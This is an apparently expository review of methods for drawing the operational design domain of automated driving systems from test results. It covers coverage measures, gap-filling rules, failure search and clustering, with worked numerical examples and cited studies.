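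Testers justify stopping at small combinations of parameters with evidence from past software failures. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST, reports that studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more, up to about six. If all failures involve t parameters or fewer, testing every t-way combination is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends four-way to six-way coverage for strong assurance.

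That evidence comes from conventional software, and there is good reason to doubt that it applies to an ODD. A software fault of this kind appears whenever certain values are combined, so one test of the combination will expose it. But CAL violated its requirements on 12% of runs in medium rain at night, so a single test of that combination would most likely have passed. Each row of a covering array therefore needs many runs when the driver is a learned system, which offsets part of the reduction in testing.

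The purpose also differs, since a software tester looks for faults to be repaired, while an engineer drawing an ODD must decide whether to admit each cell. From the nine tests above, the engineer would admit four cells for CAL under both limits, compared with twelve from the full grid. Admitting any of the eighteen untested cells would require assuming that pairs of attributes predict performance and that combining three values has no additional effect. No array can test that assumption for the combinations it leaves out.

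*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) takes a more favourable view. It calls covering arrays a good fit for neural networks that detect and classify objects, though it concedes that a fault may need more than t factors and supplements the arrays with random sampling. *ComOpT* (2021) applied t-way testing to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with constraints to exclude impossible combinations. It found situations in which the simulated car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. I think covering arrays are most useful for finding bad regions, with the full set of runs reserved for the cells a team hopes to admit.

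The guarantee also depends on how the engineer splits the attributes. If "medium rain" is one value of a single weather attribute with nine values, then covering all pairs of weather and light means running all 27 cells. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) describes the same effect in tests of models that answer questions about images, where separating the family of a disturbance from its level allows a smaller array but covers only lower-order interactions. Two teams can therefore both claim full pairwise coverage of the same conditions after testing very different numbers of cells.

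### What a coverage figure leaves out

A claim such as "our tests cover 100% of the ODD" needs a stated measure. *WM-Cov* (2026) defines two for driving simulation. Single-dimension coverage is the share of an attribute's values that appear in at least one test. Pairwise coverage is the share of value pairs that do. The paper combines them as

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair,

where Cov_d is the coverage of attribute d, the weights w_d add up to 1, and α sets the balance between the two measures. It includes pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour.

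For example, three tests from Sun's grid could be light cloud at noon, medium rain at sunset and heavy fog at night. They include every value of every attribute, so single-dimension coverage is 100%. They include 9 of the 27 pairs (33%) and 3 of the 27 cells (11%). With α at one half, the combined score is 67%.

Some test sets change several conditions at once. *WZPlanner* (2026), which plans paths through road works, replays 76 scenarios in CARLA on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses four difficulty levels that change both the light and the traffic. Both designs are sensible for comparing drivers on the same challenges, but they are much weaker for drawing a boundary, because if a driver fails on the stormy night, the results don't show whether to exclude storms, night, or only the two together.

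Coverage measures how much of the parameter space the tests reached, not how well the system performed. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, report 100% coverage from 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction. The steering manoeuvres avoided a collision 81% of the time. Even with full coverage, the acceptance criterion still has to determine which of the tested conditions the system may drive in.

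### A test from 2026

Mallak and Maalouf's experiment is close enough to Sun's to treat the same way, though they did not set out to define an ODD. They used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a driver can steer through. They varied five attributes: rural or urban setting, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other actors were cars or animals. They ran 100 episodes for each tested configuration and counted an episode as a success if it completed all 200 simulator steps, which is just under seven seconds at 30 frames per second.

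Their strongest driver put a small trainable network on top of BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision model whose weights stayed fixed. Trained only on rural roads on dry summer days with cars, it has published results for 16 configurations out of a possible 96. If we borrow Sun's limit and accept at most 5% failures, the result is an unusually tidy boundary:

| Configurations | Success | Verdict at a 5% limit |
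|---|---|---|
| Rural, day (8 tested) | 96.6% to 100% | in |
| Rural, night (2 tested) | 86.2% and 92.1% | out |
| Urban, day or night (6 tested) | 60.6% to 86.0% | out |

The eight admitted configurations include winter snow, spring and autumn, none of which were in the training data. A developer who had copied the training conditions into the ODD would therefore have drawn the boundary too narrowly. Rain on a rural road is excluded because the published results contain no test of it.

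The confidence bounds reduce this ODD as well. If each figure rests on 100 episodes, only a success rate of at least 99% shows that the failure rate is under 5%, and four of the eight configurations reach that rate. The driver also needed about 2.4 seconds for each decision, so it could not have driven a real car. Night is outside the boundary, as it was for CAL, though the newer driver's performance dropped much less at night than that of the simpler networks in the same study.

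### After retraining

Developers then work on the conditions outside the boundary for the next version. Sun does this by training on altered images, for example by adding fog or darkness to pictures the model already handles, and tests the method on vision models for traffic signs and object detection. The stated aim is to improve performance in the failed conditions while maintaining it in the original ones.

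The second half of that aim is hard to guarantee. Mallak and Maalouf retrained their BLIP-2 driver with rural summer nights added to the original data. Success in a city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, which is still far outside the boundary. But on rural autumn days with animals, success fell from 99.2% to 94.7%, which puts the failure rate just over the 5% limit. It also fell from 86.2% to 80.8% on rural summer nights with animals, which are close to the condition they had added. With 100 episodes, part of these changes may be due to chance. A team that retests only the cells it tried to repair would miss any drop in the cells it had already admitted, so every new version has to be tested on the whole grid again.

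## What may be assumed about conditions between the tested ones?

A test gives a result for one point, such as 60 km/h in 3 mm of rain an hour, but an ODD is a region. Sun's grid made this easy to overlook, because a cell such as "medium rain at sunset" stood for a band of rain intensities. Rain, speed and the height of the sun vary continuously, so however many tests a team runs, almost all the conditions in its ODD will lie between the tested ones. A team that builds its ODD outward from tests therefore needs a rule for what to assume about those conditions.

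### The smoothness assumption

Every gap-filling rule relies on some version of the same assumption: performance changes little over a short distance in the chosen attributes. One way to make this exact is to suppose that there is a number L such that, for any two conditions x and y,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where r is the true violation rate and d is the distance between the conditions. Suppose tests have shown that the rate at x is at most 3%, and the limit is 5%. Then every condition within a distance of 2%/L is acceptable too. If L is half a percentage point per mm/h of rain, the team can admit 4 mm/h on either side of the tested point. If L is ten times larger, it can admit only 0.4 mm/h.

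L is unknown for a learned driver. Tests can only give a lower bound on it, because a steeper change may always lie between two tested conditions. The distance d also requires a choice of scale, such as how many km/h of speed count as much as 1 mm/h of rain. Attributes such as road type have no natural distance.

Learned models can break this assumption because they are highly nonlinear. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* also covers disturbances to the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One kind of disturbance made the car fail at every intensity tested, including the lowest. Most LiDAR failures were collisions, and they could occur even when the object detector, measured on its own, was only slightly worse. The failure rate may still rise gradually somewhere below the lowest intensity, but the tests were too far apart to show where,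 so the results don't prove that performance drops suddenly.

Averaging helps to some extent, because a collision rate over many runs changes more gradually than the outcome of a single run, which can turn from a near miss into a collision if a pedestrian steps out a tenth of a second earlier. But averaging over pedestrians doesn't smooth out a weakness that depends on the attribute itself, such as a low sun that blinds the camera at one angle. Graded measurements can give some warning. In the same study, the car's distance from its intended path showed degradation even on runs it completed.

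Whether two conditions count as close also depends on which attributes were recorded. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the choice of parameters changed simulation results, and that different systems may need different parameters.

A team can partly check the assumption by fitting a statistical model to its results and testing next where the model is least certain. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) modelled results for a car approaching a traffic jam with a Gaussian process, which estimates the result at an untested point from nearby tests. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) explains that high uncertainty about whether a point passes or fails is a sign that the boundary is near. A model that classifies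 points in this way needs examples of both passes and failures.

The model doesn't remove the smoothness assumption, which is built into it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly warns that using neural networks to predict unsafe parameter values is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the worst cases. The model also has the same scaling problem as a full grid, because the computation needed to find a safety boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, 2021).

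### Four rules and an L-shaped set of tests

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A rectangle has speed along the bottom, from 0 to 100 km/h, and rain up the side, from 0 to 10 mm/h. The system performs acceptably at up to 40 km/h in any of this rain, and at up to 100 km/h if the rain stays below 2 mm/h. These conditions form an L, with a tall block on the left and a low strip along the bottom. The notch at the upper right, where the car drives faster than 40 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h or more, should stay outside the ODD.

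A team has tested the L every 10 km/h and every 1 mm/h, and every test has passed. Four common rules turn these points into a region:

- **Separate ranges** take the lowest and highest tested value of each attribute and admit every combination between them.
- **The convex hull** is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. It includes every straight line between two tested points.
- **An alpha-shape** starts from the whole plane and removes every place that a disc of a chosen radius α can cover without covering a tested point. Straight edges then join the points along the border.
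- **A kernel rule** gives each tested point an influence that fades with distance, and admits places where the combined influence is high enough.

If we scale the rectangle so that each side has length 1, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Wrongly admits | Wrongly excludes between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | The whole notch, 48% of the rectangle | Nothing |
| Convex hull | Half the notch, 24% | Nothing |
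| Alpha-shape, α = 0.08 | A small triangle at the inner corner, 0.5% | Nothing here, but thinly tested areas elsewhere |
| Kernel | A band along the edge, whose width depends on the settings | Thinly tested areas |

Separate ranges would let the car drive at 100 km/h in 10 mm/h of rain. The hull excludes that combination but allows 70 km/h in 5 mm/h of rain, because that point lies below the line from the top of the block to the end of the strip. Both rules apply the smoothness assumption over distances much longer than the gap between neighbouring tests.

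The alpha-shape depends heavily on α. With a radius below about 0.07, the disc fits between the tests and removes the inside of the L as well. As the radius grows, the shape fills more of the notch until it becomes the convex hull. An engineer who already knows about the L can write it as two rectangles, but a gap-filling rule is meant to find the shape when nobody knows it.

Aviation has the same problem with ranges. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues note in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that an ODD is often only part of the region its parameter ranges define. Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must work, which they draw as an irregular hexagon. They call a corner of the ranges outside the intended domain an "infeasible corner case". In the example above,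 driving at 100 km/h in 10 mm/h of rain would be one.

### The kernel method, step by step

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center, develops the kernel rule in the most detail. The procedure starts with a set of records that belong inside the ODD, called anchors, and optionally a set of points that belong outside. It first merges records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish, so that repeated records don't inflate the result.

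Each anchor xᵢ then gives every condition x a local affinity between 0 and 1,

aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²),

where k runs over the attributes and wᵢₖ is the width of the anchor's influence along attribute k. The total affinity is

a(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − aᵢ(x)).

Two anchors that each contribute 0.5 therefore give 0.75. A condition is inside the ODD if a(x) ≥ ζ, the membership threshold. At every known outside point, the affinity must stay at or below a lower ceiling, ξ < ζ. If it doesn't, the algorithm finds the outside point with the highest affinity, takes the anchor that contributes most to it, and shrinks that anchor's widths by a fixed factor. It repeats this until no outside point exceeds the ceiling, and the paper proves that the process always ends.

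For example, suppose a system has passed tests at 2 and 4 mm/h of rain, both widths are 1 mm/h, and ζ is 0.5. The affinity is 0.85 at 3 mm/h and 0.61 at 5 mm/h, so both are inside the boundary, while 6 mm/h is outside with an affinity of 0.14. If the system then fails a test at 5 mm/h and the ceiling is 0.1, the width of the anchor at 4 mm/h shrinks until the affinity at 5 mm/h falls to the ceiling. This moves the boundary to exclude 5 mm/h, but it also lowers the affinity at 3 mm/h, on the other side of the anchor, to 0.64. That condition is still inside, though the case for including it is weaker.

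The widths come from the spacing of the data. If N is the number of anchors, m is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ is the difference from anchor i to that neighbour in attribute k, the default settings give

wᵢₖ² = m² ln N · [(1 − e⁻¹⁰) exp(−dᵢₖ/m) + e⁻¹⁰].

With 1,000 anchors, the largest possible width is about 2.6 median gaps. If an anchor's nearest neighbour is three median gaps away along one attribute, its width along that attribute is about 0.6 median gaps. The method is therefore conservative where anchors are sparse. The term e⁻¹⁰ keeps the width above zero.

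To set ζ, the developer holds back some of the inside records and chooses an acceptable rate of false exclusions. With 99 held-back records and a rate of 10%, ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity. A new inside record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below ζ, provided it comes from the same source as the others. This limits false exclusions but not how many bad conditions the ODD admits. The developer must choose ξ separately, because no standard sets a value.

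### What the kernel tests found

The paper first tested the method on invented domains whose boundaries were known exactly. One was a square with a corner cut off. The paper drew between 3 and 10,000 anchors at random in this domain and checked the result on 100,000 other points. The score for ranking inside points above outside ones, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.73 with five anchors to 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

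These tests also showed why the widths must depend on the data. With fixed widths, adding anchors made the boundary less accurate, because many weak influences added up outside the true domain. The farthest wrongly admitted point was 1.0 units beyond the true boundary with fewer anchors and 3.4 units beyond it with more. With widths that shrank as the data became denser, the distance fell to 0.1 units.

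The overlap score is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. On a domain of two separate discs, the kernel region had an overlap score of 0.86 with the true region, while the convex hull, which also filled the space between the discs, scored 0.49. On a ring, the hull scored 0.898 and the kernel 0.892, although the hull had filled the hole in the middle. A region can therefore have a high overlap score and still be wrong where it matters. Two older statistical methods ranked points slightly better than the kernel in all four two-dimensional domains. The paper's case for the kernel method rests more on getting the same ODD every time from the same data.

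The method did much worse in five dimensions, where it admitted 86% of the points outside the true domain with 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5. Setting the threshold from held-back records largely solved this problem. The method then excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across three test domains, including the five-dimensional one. An ODD in many dimensions may therefore look reasonable but be almost useless because its threshold was badly chosen.

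For its real application, the paper used two neural-network systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending (VCAS) and the other by turning (HCAS). It built their ODDs from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, and compared each with a known ODD on a million points. At least 99% of the points the method admitted were inside the known ODD. But with a false-exclusion rate of 10%, it recovered only 59% of the known ODD's points for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the records contained no states from large parts of either domain. The 10% rate applies to new records like the old ones, not to the whole domain.

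The high figure for admitted points is less impressive than it sounds, because both known ODDs are plain ranges with no notch, and almost any region drawn closely around the data would stay inside them. A separate, more informative experiment cut a notch out of the VCAS domain by declaring it off limits where the other aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from its closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of held-out points from this notch, and the kernel method admitted 4.2%. Adding other points from the notch as known outside points cut the kernel method's figure to 0.55%.

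All the real data here come from aviation, and driving would add difficulties. The method treats every attribute as a number on a scale, so it counts HCAS bearings of +179° and −179° as far apart although they are almost the same direction. Road types aren't numbers, so a distance between them would have to be invented. More importantly, the anchors show where data exist, whether or not the system works well there, and the paper says that unsafe conditions in the records remain inside the ODD. The anchors for an inside-out boundary must therefore be conditions that have passed the acceptance criterion, not just ones the car has driven in.

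### An "almost safe" domain from alpha-shapes

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric*, also tried to attach a probability to the region. The attributes they use describe traffic from moment to moment. In the simplest case, these are the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead, and the gap between the two. They treat weather and road surface as unrecorded disturbances.

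The method removes recorded states connected to a collision, wraps the rest in an alpha-shape, and counts the recorded steps that start and end inside it. If N steps in a row stay inside, then with confidence 1 − β the chance of leaving in one step is at most

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

This is the same formula as the bound for a cell with no violations. The published figure averages it over different orders of the data. With β = 0.001 and 100,000 steps, ε is about 7 in 100,000. The shape contains no recorded collision states, so a car that stays inside it is safe by this definition. "Almost" refers to the remaining chance that the car leaves.

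For following another vehicle, the results were:

| Driver and data | Share of the three ranges filled by the shape | Bound on leaving, per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human car drivers, German motorways | 58% | 0.6 |
| Human truck drivers, German motorways | 44% | 3.0 |
| Short-gap program, simulated traffic | 26% | 0.8 |
| Long-gap program, simulated traffic | 33% | 0.5 |
| Short-gap program, emergency-braking tests | 20% | 13.0 |
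| Long-gap program, emergency-braking tests | 6% | 4.9 |

None of these drivers was a learned system. The two programs follow a fixed rule, and the long-gap program keeps farther back but brakes less strongly. Its domain was larger than the other program's in ordinary traffic and much smaller in the emergency tests. A domain's shape depends on which situations the data contained, so a condition outside it may be one the driver could have handled but never met.

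In the simulated traffic, the short-gap program drove 5,726 km without a collision, while the long-gap program had at least one. Yet the long-gap program did better on both figures in the table, because the method removes states connected to collisions before it draws the shape. The bound therefore describes only the remaining states.

Weng and colleagues also used the same motorway recordings for a larger case, in which they divided the car's surroundings into six zones and recorded the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each. With the car's own speed, this makes 13 dimensions. The shape filled 35% of the ranges for cars and 4% for trucks. The printed bounds, 0.0004 for cars and 0.0012 for trucks per 10,000 steps, are probably scaled wrongly, because the figure for cars would require about 170 million steps in 537 km of driving, or one every 3 mm. If the figure is instead 0.0004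 per step, there is one step every 31 m, close to the 27 m implied by the three-dimensional case.

The guarantee has weaknesses even with the right numbers. It assumes that the data are independent samples of normal driving and that the next state depends only on the present one. According to the paper, the first assumption may not hold for real recordings, and the second can fail if the driving program uses its memory of earlier states. The paper also describes the result as a probability of staying inside indefinitely, but the formula limits only the chance of leaving in a single step. For the human car drivers, that bound alone would allow a 44% chance of leaving at some point in 10,000 steps.

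Using the same data twice creates a further problem. The formula is meant for a region fixed before the test, but the alpha-shape is drawn around the safe states, so the safe steps fall inside it by construction. A team could avoid this by drawing the shape from one part of its data and counting steps in another.

### Measuring coverage in a continuous space

In a grid, coverage can be the share of cells tested. In a continuous space, a finite set of points has no volume, so every measure of coverage has to assign it one. Weng and colleagues measure occupancy, which is the volume of the alpha-shape divided by the volume of the whole space, and density, which is the number of points per unit of volume inside the shape.

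Occupancy depends on the rule used to fill the gaps. In the L-shaped example, the same tests give an occupancy of 100% with separate ranges, 76% with the convex hull and 52.5% with the alpha-shape. A high figure can therefore come from a rule that fills more of the gaps rather than from more testing. Density can help show how much of the shape is filled in this way. For the car drivers, it was 7.7 points per unit in three dimensions and about 0.00000000000015 in thirteen. These figures aren't directly comparable because their units differ, but such a low density in thirteen dimensions means that most of the shape is far from any recorded state.

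*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with other coverage measures. A convex hull does not reflect how densely the data fill it. Placing a sphere around each sample gives a result that depends on the radius and can exceed 100% coverage. Estimating data density works better for finding thinly covered areas.

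Their own method divides each attribute into bins, and coverage is complete only when every required combination of bins contains at least one data point. The method responds to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which asks developers to cover the whole ODD but doesn't say how to demonstrate that coverage. The developer may first remove combinations that are physically impossible or pose no danger, but should keep any whose relevance is uncertain.

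They tried it on a version of the vertical collision-avoidance system, whose five variables gave 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the other aircraft's vertical speed and the system's previous advice as one bin each reduced this to 192,000. In the chosen scenarios, the other aircraft flies level and the aircraft carrying the system climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, so a large difference in height cannot disappear in a few seconds. Removing such cases, and those where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations.

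The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. This is unsurprising, since the scenarios behind the data were not designed for coverage, and the method lists the missing combinations to test next. Even 100% coverage would not necessarily mean that every original value had been tested. The nine values of the previous advice were merged, so a test with any one of them counts for all nine, even if the network responds differently to each.

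As with a grid, full coverage would not show that performance is acceptable, since a bin counts as covered even if its only scenario ended in a collision. Stefani and colleagues add that, in software testing, running a faulty part of a program reveals the fault only if the fault disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output. They also note that their bins divide the inputs, not the network's internal representation of them. The network may represent two conditions in the same bin very differently, and a test of one may then be weak evidence of how the car will handle the other.

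## How is a boundary built inward from clustered failures?

The outside-in method starts with the widest set of conditions in which engineers would like the car to drive, then removes the parts where the system fails. The engineers collect failures from road records and simulation, and describe each one by its attributes or by learned features, the numbers a neural network computes from its input. A clustering algorithm groups similar failures, and the engineers turn each group into a readable rule, such as "no driving at night in heavy rain". They then exclude those conditions or repair the system, and search for more failures.

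Sun's lane-following results give an example of such rules. Sun worked outward and admitted twelve of the 27 cells for CAL, the better of the two learned drivers. If we start with all 27 and remove "night", "heavy rain" and "medium or heavy fog", the same twelve remain. The direction makes no difference here because every cell has a result. Developers usually cut inward when the domain is too large to test in full, so the boundary depends on which failures they find and how they group them.

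### Finding failures

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, distinguish between detecting edge cases in existing records and generating them in simulation. An edge case is a rare situation that still needs designers' attention. Records contain real events, but few records are public. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used 1,500 dashcam videos from human-driven cars because no failure logs from automated vehicles were publicly available. Its clusters included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes. These clusters suggest what to test, but an automated car may fail in conditions that people find easy.

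In simulation, engineers can direct tests towards failures. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) sets out the usual formulation, which has a system, a domain of test inputs, fitness functions that score each test, and an oracle that determines whether it passed. The score might be the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian during a run. A half-metre gap is closer to a collision than a five-metre gap, so the search algorithm tries more inputs like the one that produced it.

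A search also has to cover scenarios unlike those already known to fail. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one language model to propose scenarios and a second to criticise them before simulation. The first model then either varies a scenario that caused problems or tries something new. Clustering the results helps identify triggering conditions, the safety standard ISO 21448's term for circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. A successful search makes unknown unsafe scenarios known, but any that remain unknown stay inside an outside-in ODD.

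Some collisions found by a search are not the system's fault. If another car swerves in one metre ahead, braking may not help. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, dealt with this in tests of two trained driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway. They trained an adversary vehicle to cause collisions, but counted a collision as valid only if the adversary had respected a safe distance. For a car following at speed v_f behind a vehicle at speed v_l, their settings give

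d = (v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2 v_f + 5,

with speeds in metres per second and distance in metres. The formula assumes that both vehicles can brake at 5 m/s² and that the controller reacts in 0.2 seconds. A car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 25 m/s needs 38.5 metres. If the adversary cuts in closer than that, the collision does not count against the controller.

A genetic algorithm then replayed the adversary's manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. It found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone did with the same test budget. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped about 200 distinct failures for each controller into about twelve patterns by the order of events such as cut-ins and braking.

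Another option is to search for the boundary directly. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, look for pairs of inputs that lie close together but produce very different outputs. They score a pair a and b for a program P by

(distance between P(a) and P(b)) / (distance between a and b).

This method was tested on ordinary software, but it could also work for violation rates. If the rate rises from 2% at 3 mm/h of rain to 12% at 4 mm/h, the score is 10 percentage points per mm/h. If the rate then rises to 13% at 5 mm/h, the score between 4 and 5 mm/h is only 1, so the boundary probably lies between 3 and 4 mm/h.

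All these searches depend on the simulator. Sorokin (2025) found more valid failures on average, and found the first one more efficiently, by using several simulators at once. Learned simulators, which predict what a robot will see after each action, may hide failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on pairs of nearby conditions between which a robot's success rate changed. In one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the simulators' responses understated the change. These were manipulation tasks, so the figure doesn't apply to driving, but a driving simulator with the same fault would make the boundary too wide.

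### Clustering seven failures

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups points that lie close together. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points, including itself, lie within the radius of it. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and other points join a cluster if they are within the radius of one of its core points. DBSCAN labels any remaining points as noise.

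Take the earlier rectangle of speed from 0 to 100 km/h and rain from 0 to 10 mm/h, with both attributes scaled to run from 0 to 1. A different invented system has failed seven times, at these points:

- (0.70, 0.80), (0.75, 0.82) and (0.72, 0.87), fast driving in heavy rain
- (0.20, 0.90), (0.25, 0.95) and (0.28, 0.88), slow driving in heavy rain
- (0.50, 0.30), a single failure at 50 km/h in 3 mm/h of rain

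With a radius of 0.1 and a minimum of three points, DBSCAN finds the two groups and labels the single failure as noise. The simplest rule for each group is to exclude the smallest box that contains it. These boxes cover speeds of 70 to 75 km/h in 8.0 to 8.7 mm/h of rain, and 20 to 28 km/h in 8.8 to 9.5 mm/h. If the engineers exclude only clusters, the single failure stays inside the ODD.

Other radii give quite different boundaries from the same failures:

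| Radius | Result | Share of the rectangle inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No clusters, seven noise points | 0% |
| 0.10 | Two clusters of three, one noise point | 0.9% |
| 0.45 | One cluster of six, one noise point | 8.3% |
| 0.55 | One cluster of seven | 35.8% |

At a radius of 0.45, the two groups merge because their nearest members are 0.43 apart. The single box covers about nine times the area of the two separate ones and excludes driving at 50 km/h in 8.5 mm/h of rain, where nobody has seen a failure. At a radius of 0.1, raising the minimum to four turns all seven failures into noise.

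In this example, any radius from 0.08 to 0.42 gives the same two clusters, so the choice is easy. Real failures may not separate so neatly, and the scale of the attributes also affects the result. If the engineers had scaled rain from 0 to 50 mm/h instead, differences in rain would count for a fifth as much. With a radius of 0.25, the original scale gives two clusters and one isolated failure. On the new scale, that failure links the two groups, and all seven failures form one cluster.

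Connecting points through their neighbours also means that DBSCAN can follow long, irregular clusters, as *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020) notes. K-means, another common algorithm, splits the points into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre, and it works best when the clusters are roughly round. It has no noise label, so with two clusters it would put the single failure into the fast group, whose box would grow to about forty times its original size.

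### What to do with a lone failure

A lone failure may have occurred by chance in conditions where the violation rate is acceptable, or it may be the only evidence so far of a failure region that the search has barely entered. DBSCAN cannot distinguish these cases. *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) treats its outliers as especially valuable, because many of the generated failures may be nearly identical rear-end collisions that add little information.

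The engineers can therefore return to the lone failure and run the same conditions many times, with fresh traffic and pedestrians. If 100 new runs produce at most one violation, the true rate is below 5%, by the same bound as for Sun's cells. The engineers should leave the original failure out of the count, since they chose these conditions because of it. If the new runs produce more violations, they can test nearby speeds and rain intensities to find how far the problem extends.

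### From a cluster to a rule

Engineers need successful runs as well as failures to place the edge of a box, because failures alone don't show where the failures stop. The fast box above ends at 75 km/h only because the search found no failure at 80 km/h, a speed it may never have tested. The later discussion of the margin covers how far a rule should reach beyond the known failures.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues used successes in this way in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), for in-car neural networks that estimate the position of the driver's head and face. The method first clusters the real images that a network got wrong, using heatmaps of the neurons that contributed most to each output. For each cluster, a search produces similar simulated images, some that the network gets wrong and some that it gets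 right. An algorithm then compares the two kinds and produces a rule in terms of the simulator's settings. In one example, the network fails when the driver turns their head more than 60 degrees and the angle of the light is above 45 degrees.

Comparing failed images with successful ones matters because failures can share properties that don't cause them. A search might produce many failed images of people with blue eyes, even if eye colour has no effect on the network, and the successful images help the algorithm ignore eye colour. Fahmy and colleagues found rules for regions where accuracy dropped by as much as 80%, and retraining on new images from these regions improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The networks are old and do not drive the car, but the study covers the whole sequence from clusters to rules to retraining.

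*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses decision trees on simulation results to refine the boundaries of ODD attributes for automated valet parking. A tree splits the results by one attribute at a time, for example by speed and then by rain, until most runs in each branch have the same outcome. Each branch is a readable rule, and both successes and failures determine where its edges lie.

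Another approach skips the clusters and starts with readable attributes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) labels images by ODD attributes, then ranks combinations of labels by their errors and the number of images they contain. This is called slice discovery because each combination is a "slice" of the data. Wrong labels can hide a weakness. For example, if a network misses 20% of pedestrians at night and 2% by day, but a quarter of the images labelled "night" were taken by day, the measured error for "night" is only 15.5%. The paper therefore corrects the errors for label noise before ranking the slices again.

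An algorithm can also produce too many rules. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used K-means to group real crash reports into four clusters and generated 9,165 rules, each with at most three items. It ranked them by lift, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated, and summarised the top ten for each cluster. With so many candidates, some strong-looking rules will be coincidences. Even if none of the 9,165 rules described a real association, about 458 would pass separate tests at the 5% level. *GH-ESD* (2025) addresses a similar problem in object detection by proposing error patterns and then verifying them statistically.

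Rules may also stop matching the evidence as testing continues. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) changes parts of a rule, such as a number or a comparison, when observed outcomes contradict it, and aims to keep the rules that were already consistent. If a team had excluded all rain above 4 mm/h and later runs showed acceptable performance up to 6 mm/h, it could raise the limit without rewriting the rest of the ODD.

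### Exclude or repair

Only some rules describe conditions that a developer can exclude. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined the errors of a car detector and found that one slice came mainly from an airport. In another slice, only 12% of detections were correct, because the detector often labeled motorcycles as cars or motorcycles blocked its view. A developer can exclude an airport from the ODD as a zone, but motorcycles may appear on almost any public road. Excluding them would leave little of the domain, so the developer has to repair the detector instead.

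Humeniuk and colleagues' patterns are also mostly ones to address by repairing the driving system, because the developer cannot stop other drivers from changing lanes or braking. An ODD could exclude dense traffic or high speeds, where those manoeuvres may be more dangerous, but the clusters alone don't show that this would prevent the failures.

The number of failures in a cluster is a poor guide to which cluster needs attention first. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving VLAs (vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into driving actions) under disturbances of increasing strength. The models stayed within the study's limit on path error up to a strength of 50 in lane keeping and 70 at stop signals and intersections. Yet the failures at stop signals and intersections were more serious. The two highest severity bands contained 11.8% of failures at stop signals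 and 8.8% at intersections, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. The figures come from 4,156 failures across seven types of scenario. A team that excluded conditions in order of how easily they caused failures would deal with the less serious failures first.

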